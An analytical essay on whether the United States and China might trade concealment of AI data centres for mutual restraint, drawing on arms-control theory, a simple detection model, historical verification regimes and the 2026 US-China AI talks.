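In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis doubted that sabotage could stop a rival's AI project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In the war games Abecassis had attended, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects but never halted them. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, since defending against it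 takes resources away from research.

Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that six months after the Gulf strikes, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline and the company could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, but most customers had resumed work in other regions. A physical attack can therefore disable a site for half a year, although the continuing war may have slowed repairs. Whether it stops the work depends on how much spare capacity the owner has elsewhere, which is another reason the pledge would need to limit dispersal.

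A rival might also be too frightened to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be riskier still. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

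Wildeford and Delaney suggest that, instead of making such a pledge, the United States could fortify its AI development, make its progress hard to judge, and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a milder version, in which Washington would commit to sanctions and diplomatic penalties for the theft of AI models or attacks on AI infrastructure. A government with that policy could still agree not to dig bunkers, but it would be trying to deter the sabotage that the pledge is meant to keep possible.

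A reader defending MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that a state could impose part of the rule without an agreement, by threatening to attack any large underground data centre. The threat would be most credible during construction, when the site is visible and still vulnerable. After Iran's strikes, though, the threatened government might only be trying to protect its computers from someone else.

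## The case for trading concealment for restraint, premise by premise

After Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres, a government has good reason to hide, bury or scatter its AI chips. It would give up that protection only for something worth more, and supporters of declared sites offer a rival's restraint. Each state would leave its sites open to observation, and each would limit its AI development because it could see the other doing the same. The trade makes sense for both if five premises hold:

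1. Each side gains more from the other's restraint than it loses by its own.
2. Exposure shows that a state is complying without revealing too much else.
3. The other side would detect cheating in time to respond.
4. Detection would cost a cheating state more than it could gain.
5. A state could bear the loss of its hidden reserve if the deal collapsed.

### What a rival's restraint is worth

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) begins with the waste in an arms race. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and two rivals could both spend less and end up in the same relative position. AI adds the danger of accidents. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on AI that matches people at most mental work, Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes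 companies to cut corners on safety. If its rival slowed down, a developer would have more time for testing.

The two governments can want the deal for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side.

A state that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept this trade. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concedes that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint. He expects the leader to stay out of an agreement if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive.

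James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any lead would be so decisive. He argues that AI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm another. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, keep its control systems off outside networks, or add other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, the United States or China could lose the AI race and still be safe from conquest, so the leader would give up less by holding back. But a rival's restraint would also matter less, because a rival that did not hold back would be less of a threat.

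Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments will also act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. The first premise therefore depends on beliefs, which inspectors cannot check. A president who expects AI to produce a decisive weapon will place a high value on a lead, even if Fearon turns out to be right.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman think states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere at any time because the inspectors would learn too much. Since such inspections could address the fear of cheating, they think this fear alone doesn't explain why states avoid arms control, as many people assume it does.

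In the model, one state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by arming too or by attacking. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state does not try it, but must not reveal so much that the second state would rather use the information to attack than keep the deal. More access makes cheating easier to catch but also makes an attack more attractive. If deterring cheating requires more access than the first state can safely give, the two states cannot make a deal.

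In the model, if monitoring carried no security cost, the two states could always agree, even if cheating were very tempting and the response to it slow. With perfect monitoring, the second state would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. On this theory, a decisive prize does not by itself rule out a deal on AI. But the result depends on near-perfect monitoring, which is doubtful for small AI sites.

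Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.
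- **Europe between the world wars.** Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have exposed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
- **The INF Treaty.** The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty worked with much narrower access.

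Khrushchev's fear that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness fits the same pattern. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off can prevent a deal but not how often it does. The Iraqi case is the most instructive for AI, because a state that was not cheating behaved as if it were.

By this theory, a ban on concealment is better than more intrusive monitoring. Satellites photograph data centres with or without an agreement, so leaving the cooling fans uncovered reveals little new information. Sharing serial numbers, floor plans and records of what the chips have run reveals much more.

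### Technologies woven into civilian life

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. They compare 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and sort them by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much inspectors learn by accident.

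| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Nuclear technology: a deal needs inspections, but states can tolerate them |
| **Many uses** | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on limited visits | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no deals |

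Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". A technology can move between the boxes. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 partly because the rockets that launched satellites looked like the ones that carried warheads. Within a few years the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown larger and stood at well-known launch sites, so observers could easily tell the two apart.

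Nuclear inspectors face a harder task because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States have still accepted them because a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to Moscow, but they raised no wider military danger.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the same algorithms can serve a factory or an army. An inspector would have to examine the code to tell which, and the code could reveal a great deal about both. In their 2025 essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed" when applied to the large general-purpose models that other AI products use.

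This verdict is most convincing for a treaty that bans military AI and allows civilian AI. But a limit on chips or on the size of training runs applies to both, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars, which would have been easy to check but would have deprived their economies of cars and lorries. A strict limit on AI chips would likewise hold back medical research and business software along with weapons.

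A limit on chips also doesn't prevent accidental disclosure. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who came only to check whether a training run had exceeded a limit could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are.

Arms control has sometimes managed to separate the two kinds of information. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. For AI, a trusted cluster that reports only a pass or fail could do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that a trusted data centre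 for rerunning parts of a training run would take one to six years to develop. It also warned that a dishonest developer might find false training records that lead to the same model.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better sensors could make agreement harder, because these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may collect. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and domestic opponents of the deal use those doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying.

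AI speeds up this cycle. Software that detects a banned training run in monitoring data could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. A rival could store the data and analyse it again years later with better software. A cautious government would assume that the rival will eventually learn everything the data could reveal. More powerful monitoring could therefore leave fewer terms that both sides would accept.

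How much doubt to tolerate is a political judgement that can't be made with instruments, and so were the numbers of inspections that Washington and Moscow proposed in the test ban talks. American opponents of a ban also pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the most alarming ones. Daley expects the same tactic in debates about hidden training runs.

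Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about technology than Daley, and credit satellites with making SALT I possible. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of monitoring. A sharper satellite camera makes cheating easier to detect without any new concession from the state being photographed. Handing over chip records is a concession, and better analysis makes those records more revealing. Daley's argument is therefore strong against inspections and automatic reporting from chips, but weaker against a ban on concealment. It still has some force there, because a state that promises not to cover its sites must accept whatever future cameras reveal.

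Daley's main remedy for information leaks is to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says the research does not show that the method would work across a whole treaty against a determined government.

### A small model

Some invented numbers can show how the premises interact. Suppose a state gains G points if it cheats undetected and loses L points if the other side detects it, compared with keeping the deal. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

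(1 − p) × G − p × L.

This is zero or less, so that compliance pays, when p is at least G ÷ (G + L).

If the prize is modest, with G at 40 and L at 60, compliance is the better choice when the probability of detection is at least 40 ÷ 100, or 40 percent.

Now suppose a secret lead in AI could settle the contest for good, raising G to 540. The required probability becomes 540 ÷ 600, or 90 percent.

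**Late detection.** A state that has finished its training run and copied the AI model keeps most of its gain even if inspectors arrive the next day. The analysis should therefore count only timely detection, so the table multiplies the chance of ever detecting a violation by the share of detections that come early enough.

| Monitoring | Ever detected | Share in time | Detected in time | Cost of exposure |
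|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and a ban on concealment | 30% | 50% | 15% | 5 points |
| The same, with limited inspections | 60% | 60% | 36% | 20 points |
| Full access | 90% | 80% | 72% | 45 points |

Limited inspections appear to pass the 40 percent test easily, since they detect 60 percent of violations. Counting only timely detections, they narrowly fail.

**Losses from exposure.** Suppose the deal is worth 30 points to each state before subtracting losses from exposure. Full access deters cheating, but each state loses 45 points from exposure, so neither would sign. Under the other two systems, each state loses less than 30 points, but neither system deters cheating. All three fail, although both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

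A trusted data centre could make the deal worthwhile if it cut the loss caused by full access from 45 points to 20. Each state would then come out 10 points ahead and would still not gain by cheating. This works only for the modest prize, because with a decisive prize even full access falls short of the required 90 percent.

In the model, the fourth premise is also stronger than necessary. With a 72 percent chance of timely detection, a 210-point penalty would deter a state from cheating for a 540-point prize. The penalty has to exceed the prize only when the chance of timely detection is below 50 percent.

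The relevant probability is the weakest check's chance of detecting a violation. However, Baker and colleagues note that a state could split a large violation into smaller ones covered by different checks, which could make detection either more or less likely.

### A shrinking window

Daley writes that a system that detects a banned run after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The time available to detect a run depends partly on the limit. A large site could exceed MIRI's training limit in under an hour, so monitoring for that rule would have to be almost continuous.

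*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies the timing in a fuller model, in which a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development. In the main example, which uses illustrative values, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer, and 1.0 from an open race. A successful cheat therefore gains 0.7 and a detected one loses 1.5, so the required probability of detection is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. The model includes the cost of monitoring but omits the harm to security from exposure.

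At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the work would go faster if it began later. It would take 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors with a 32 percent chance of detecting the work within 12 months would have only about a 17 percent chance within 5.7 months. Restoring the 32 percent chance would take about twice as much monitoring, and in Gan's example the two countries stop finding the monitoring worth the expense after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends this to almost 32 months.

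The window shrinks because Gan assumes computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow this growth, which is an argument for controlling chip factories as well as training runs.

The problem is worse between close rivals. A follower that has as many chips as the leader but is six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

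A 32 percent chance of detection also means that a state that cheated would succeed about two times in three. That chance of detection deters a government that weighs the odds as modeled, but it offers little protection against a reckless one. Limiting the chance of a successful breakout to one in ten would require about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause.

### Whether anyone would punish a cheat

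A state that detects a violation has to respond. It could resume its own AI development, but Gan shows that the threat to do so may not be believable. In one version of the model, an all-out race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than join it. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from violating the deal. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. When a race is more dangerous, both states need the deal more, but their threats to end it are less believable.

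Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. Daley suggests a series of steps, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets. In the small model, though, cutting the penalty L from 60 to 20 raises the required probability of detection from 40 to 67 percent.

The best answer to this problem may be to reduce what a cheat can gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips that could help enforce an agreement, argues that verification makes it harder for a state to build a large lead in secret. A state that has to keep its hidden sites small to escape satellites has less computing to cheat with. If that cut G from 40 to 10, a penalty of 20 would be enough with a 33 percent chance of timely detection. A ban on concealment could therefore help even if it missed some sites, as long as those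 sites were too small to matter. Better algorithms would weaken this argument because small sites could do more with the same computing.

### Looking for an AI submarine

If the deal collapses, a state that gave up its hidden chips would face a rival that knows where its data centres are, and it would need years to build new ones in secret. The nuclear powers avoided this problem with missile submarines, which the other side could count as they left the shipyard but could not find at sea. AI has several partial equivalents, but none is as good.

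Copies of trained models are the easiest to protect. A state could keep them on drives in a vault, where they would survive the loss of every data centre. But they need chips to run, and no rival could count the copies or confirm what they can do.

Spreading the chips over many declared sites would make them harder to destroy all at once without hiding any of them, so a ban on concealment would allow it. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict it, as would a pledge meant to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage.

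The closest AI equivalent to a missile on patrol would be a sealed reserve of chips. Inspectors could count the chips and seal them in containers, which the owner could then move to a secret store. But while a hidden missile still counts toward an arms treaty's limit on the number of missiles, an AI treaty limits what chips are used for, and the owner could put hidden chips to forbidden use as soon as it broke the seals. The reserve would be safe for the other side only if the chips could not run without something that side controlled, and then the owner could not rely on them if the treaty collapsed.

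Fearon's argument suggests that a country that lost all its data centres may still be safe from conquest, because its submarines would carry nuclear weapons that an enemy could not safely attack. This makes the fifth premise plausible for the United States and China as far as survival is concerned. The argument does not cover the loss of economic power or exposure to cyberattacks, and it does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

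Hardening declared sites would reduce the harm if the agreement collapsed, but it conflicts with the pledge to leave them exposed. Mueller writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

### Leaders, laggards and a duty to warn

The model so far treats the two states alike. In practice, a leader that expects to win gives up more by slowing down, while the laggard gains time. Daley therefore expects a laggard to welcome monitoring that a confident leader would refuse.

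Gan's model reaches a different conclusion because a pause also freezes the leader's advantage. A leader that would probably come out ahead in an open race gains slightly more from the pause than the follower does, and the follower is more tempted to cheat. Raising the leader's expected share of control from 50 to 55 percent shortens the workable pause from 19 months to 11. A government that expects to win without a disaster will be reluctant to pause, like the leader Daley describes, but one that fears a disaster during the race may be glad to stop while it is ahead.

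Some laggards would also dislike a pause. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first and then put it to better use. In Gan's model, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, so a country in that position would lose its main source of progress if the leader stopped.

Daley therefore considers a weaker deal, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Neither would have to stop training. The country ahead could keep its lead but would lose the advantage of surprise, and the country behind would have time to respond. He thinks the deal is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead would last.

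A state has less reason to cheat on a duty to warn than on a cap, because it can legally carry out the same run after declaring it. Getting caught would also harm it less, because losing a warning system is less serious than losing a cap. If the gain from cheating (G) fell from 40 to 15 and the loss from being caught (L) fell from 60 to 30, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would fall only from 40 to 33 percent. If both fell in the same proportion, it would not change.

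The weaker deal also achieves less. A government that gives up concealment in exchange for warnings gets no restraint from its rival, and a warning is useful only if the government can respond to it. Some advances would produce no warning. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities by using more computing on each answer, with no new training run to declare.

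## What states have given up before, and where the United States and China stand

Governments have given up secrecy before in exchange for concessions from rivals. The Soviet Union agreed in 1986 and 1987 to admit foreign inspectors, more than thirty countries opened their airspace to one another under the Open Skies Treaty, and Iran, under the 2015 nuclear deal, let inspectors into a uranium plant inside a mountain. All three bargains later collapsed or shrank. The United States and China have made no comparable bargain over AI compute sites, and the official statements on their 2026 talks do not mention one.

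### Moscow lets inspectors in

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. The Soviet refusal to admit inspectors hindered both. In January 1986 he offered on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. His government's first binding commitment, to accept inspections of its military exercises, was more modest. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, announced it that August in Stockholm, where 35 states were negotiating rules to make a surprise attack in Europe harder.

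The Stockholm Document of September 1986 required each state to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and they could stay for 48 hours. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and the host could keep inspectors out of defence installations and other sensitive places. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

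Moscow gave up much more in the INF Treaty that December, which let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases and stationed them at a factory gate. In return, the United States destroyed 846 missiles, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. Admitting inspectors was also less risky for Moscow than it would have been under Khrushchev, when the Soviet arsenal was much weaker than the American one.

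The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The rules on military exercises carried over into a later agreement, the Vienna Document. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the Ukrainian border. Ukraine said Russia did not answer. Russia invaded later that month. Commercial satellites had been photographing the troops for weeks, so finding them did not require an inspection.

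### Flights over each other's territory

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1989. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Each member gave up the right to keep the others' unarmed observation aircraft away from secret sites. A member that gave 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived could photograph any part of another's territory, and the host could restrict the flight only for safety reasons.

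In return, each country could fly over the others. The countries without good satellites gained most, because any member could get copies of the photographs. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, and the country being flown over could examine them before the flight and send its own officers along. Members flew more than 1,500 missions.

From 2014 Russia limited the length of observation flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic. It also refused flights close to the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii. In May 2020 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, and it did so that November. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, cited the Russian restrictions and said Russia appeared to be using the photographs to choose targets for precision weapons.

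Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass photographs of Russia to the United States. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but it no longer covers the United States and Russia, the two countries whose forces had mattered most.

The United States lost little by leaving because its satellites were better than the aircraft it was giving up. A ban on concealment has a similar weakness. Once a government can see most of a rival's AI sites, it may think it would lose little by abandoning the ban, and notice the loss only when the rival starts covering its sites.

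### Fordow, the plant inside a mountain

Iran built Fordow, a plant for enriching uranium, under perhaps 80 metres of rock near the city of Qom. It reported the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, only in September 2009. President Obama made it public a few days later, and American officials said they had known of it for years. Iran said it had built the plant underground because of threats of military attack.

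Iran also argued that it did not have to declare a plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA replied that the duty began with the decision to build. An AI treaty could run into the same dispute. MIRI's draft requires states to register clusters of chips, so a state could apparently finish an empty bunker before it had anything to declare.

Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to keep uranium out of Fordow for 15 years. It left in place 1,044 of the site's roughly 2,700 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but could not use them for enrichment. IAEA inspectors could visit every day. Iran also accepted limits on its other plants. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted sanctions, and Iran regained access to money frozen abroad.

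The deal's procedure for gaining access to suspected undeclared sites could take up to 24 days. When critics complained about the delay, the deal's defenders replied that uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find long afterwards. AI chips leave no such traces, so a state with 24 days' warning could empty a server room before inspectors arrived.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, and three years later it was enriching uranium there to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It also cut back the inspectors' access from February 2021.

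Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States dropped twelve of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September.

The deal had stopped the dangerous work at Fordow but left the fortified building in place, so Iran could start again within 18 months of the American withdrawal. This supports the argument for limiting hardening as well as activity. The bunker did not save the plant, but it meant that only a country with very heavy bombs had a good chance of destroying it. The history is discouraging, though, for a government deciding whether to expose its sites. Iran let inspectors in, lost much of what it had received in return, and was bombed seven years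 after the American withdrawal. Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of helping Iran's enemies.

### What the bargains have in common

Political change came before all three agreements. Gorbachev needed better relations with the West, the collapse of communist governments made Open Skies possible, and Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013 after he promised to seek relief from sanctions. The governments also knew what they would get in return, whether destroyed missiles, flights over their neighbours, or access to money. A rival's promise to hold back in AI is harder to value, because much of the restraint would consist of things that never happen.

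None of the three agreements gave inspectors unlimited access. Soviet hosts could close sensitive places to inspectors, Open Skies restricted the cameras that aircraft could carry, and Iran could dispute visits to undeclared sites. These limits made openness tolerable, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory of why arms control is rare. Poor detection alone did not cause any of the three agreements to collapse.

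Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the Iran deal between 2018 and 2020. NATO allies largely shared his complaints about Russian conduct under the first two. Iran, however, lost the benefits of its deal while inspectors were reporting that it complied. A Chinese official would have good reason to ask what would happen to declared AI sites after the next American election.

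These three cases cannot show how likely such a bargain is. They leave out governments that refused to negotiate, and two of the three mainly concern Washington and Moscow. Only the Fordow case involved a buried site, and Iran was far weaker than the countries demanding access. None involved a technology that private companies were building for hundreds of millions of customers and that both sides thought might decide the balance of power.

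### China's record on openness

In November 2025 China's State Council Information Office (2025) published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on the subject in twenty years. The white paper repeated China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first but gave only a limited explanation for the growth of its arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). China held around 300 warheads for decades and now has around 600, according to estimates in The Strategist's *Want an explanation for China's nuclear build-up?*.

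China does not publish how many weapons it has. Like Khrushchev, its leaders may not want a stronger rival to learn how few there are. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) doubts that Beijing would ever have been more open in the white paper.

Satellites have filled part of the gap. In 2021 private researchers found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. Inflatable domes hid the work at many of them, but the rows of identical domes also helped the researchers recognise the silo field. The domes may have been for keeping out sand and weather, and China had signed no ban on concealment. SALT II would have prohibited such domes, whatever their purpose, if they impeded verification.

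The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* quotes the Pentagon's assessment that Beijing "continues to demonstrate no appetite" for arms control talks. In its white paper, however, China says it has reported its military spending to the UN every year since 2007 and has signed or ratified more than 20 arms control treaties, according to China Daily. Under one of these treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors already visit Chinese industrial plants. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes China's overall policy as selective transparency on its own terms.

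The record therefore suggests that China would resist a bilateral rule that exposed its nuclear forces, but it is weaker evidence of how China would treat data centres. Local officials publicised the construction of Huawei's site at Horinger, which was not covered by a dome. A site that the Chinese military considered its own would be a harder test of whether China would accept a ban on concealment.

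President Xi's public statements on AI in 2026 are about controlling the technology. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain "always under human control" (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A country can monitor its own AI systems closely without letting anyone else see them.

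### American policy on data centres

American policy is to build quickly. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. An executive order that July sped up federal permits for data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power and directed agencies to offer them federal land. Sites of that size are ten times as large as the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. The United States is therefore making most of its AI computing easy to find, though it has not promised to do so.

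But America's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies that could withstand attacks by the most capable governments. An administration that carried out this plan could not adopt Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal to keep its most sensitive sites open to sabotage, though it might still agree not to put them underground.

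The Action Plan also suggests using location-checking features on advanced chips to make sure exported ones stay out of countries of concern. Washington would then know more about where American chips are abroad without offering similar information about chips at home.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If so, Nvidia's sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips, and inspectors checking a register like MIRI's would have to rely more on Chinese manufacturers' records.

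### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. A Fudan University analysis, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), welcomed the agreement as a more pragmatic approach. Officials from the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid and constructive. Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

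Xi's visit to Washington that month produced the most specific text so far. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two measures in almost the same words but calls the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders wanted to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

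The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

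Bessent gave a fuller account the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, whatever AI recommends. The Chinese account does not mention this agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work. Satellites could not verify compliance, because a missile launch looks the same whether a human or an AI made the decision.

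Neither the Chinese texts of September and November nor the White House's passage on AI mentions site declarations, inspections or concealment. They also do not mention limits on chips or training runs, and without such limits there would be nothing for a ban on concealment to help verify. The incident channel would let one government tell the other about an AI system that had gone wrong, but the published wording does not require either government to answer questions about a building.

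### Would Beijing cheat?

Some American analysts think Washington should keep these subjects off the agenda. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down, and because it "intends to cheat". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published their paper in July 2026.

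Their most persuasive point concerns domestic law. If the United States signed a treaty, American courts would enforce it against American companies. The Chinese Communist Party is not bound by China's courts and could ensure that Chinese companies ignored the same rules. An American company would also struggle to hide a violation from reporters, residents and its own staff. Residents of Memphis could complain about xAI's extra gas turbines, whereas a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military data centre would be taking an enormous risk. The same rules could therefore expose much more in the United States than in China. Because satellites photograph both countries, a ban on concealment would reduce this imbalance but not remove it.

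Dodge and Hochberg also cite evidence that chips are hard to track. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. An owner who obtained chips illegally is unlikely to report them for a treaty register.

Their claim about China's intentions has weaker support. They infer it mainly from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties, and offer no direct evidence of a plan to cheat on an AI treaty. Being behind would explain why China wanted a treaty, but a country that benefits from its rival's restraint has something to lose if it is caught cheating. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow broke the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk, but it also removed covers after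 American complaints, and inspectors later helped verify the destruction of its INF missiles.

Their argument about verification is also in tension with the policy they recommend. They write that computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because the same AI model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack. But they want the United States to deny China chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools, which would require tracking many of the same things without access to Chinese sites. They acknowledge that current controls leak and call for stricter ones. Their objection, like Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about AI arms control, is weaker against a limit on chips.

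The paper's broader reply is that denial needs no agreement from Beijing, so Chinese cheating cannot make it collapse. That is an advantage, but denial gives China no reason to show Washington anything, and it encourages China to make chips whose production American officials cannot track.

### American intentions, seen from China

According to Asia Times (2026), many Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected it to tighten controls on China anyway. On this view, the United States might use an agreement to learn about Chinese AI while continuing to hold it back.

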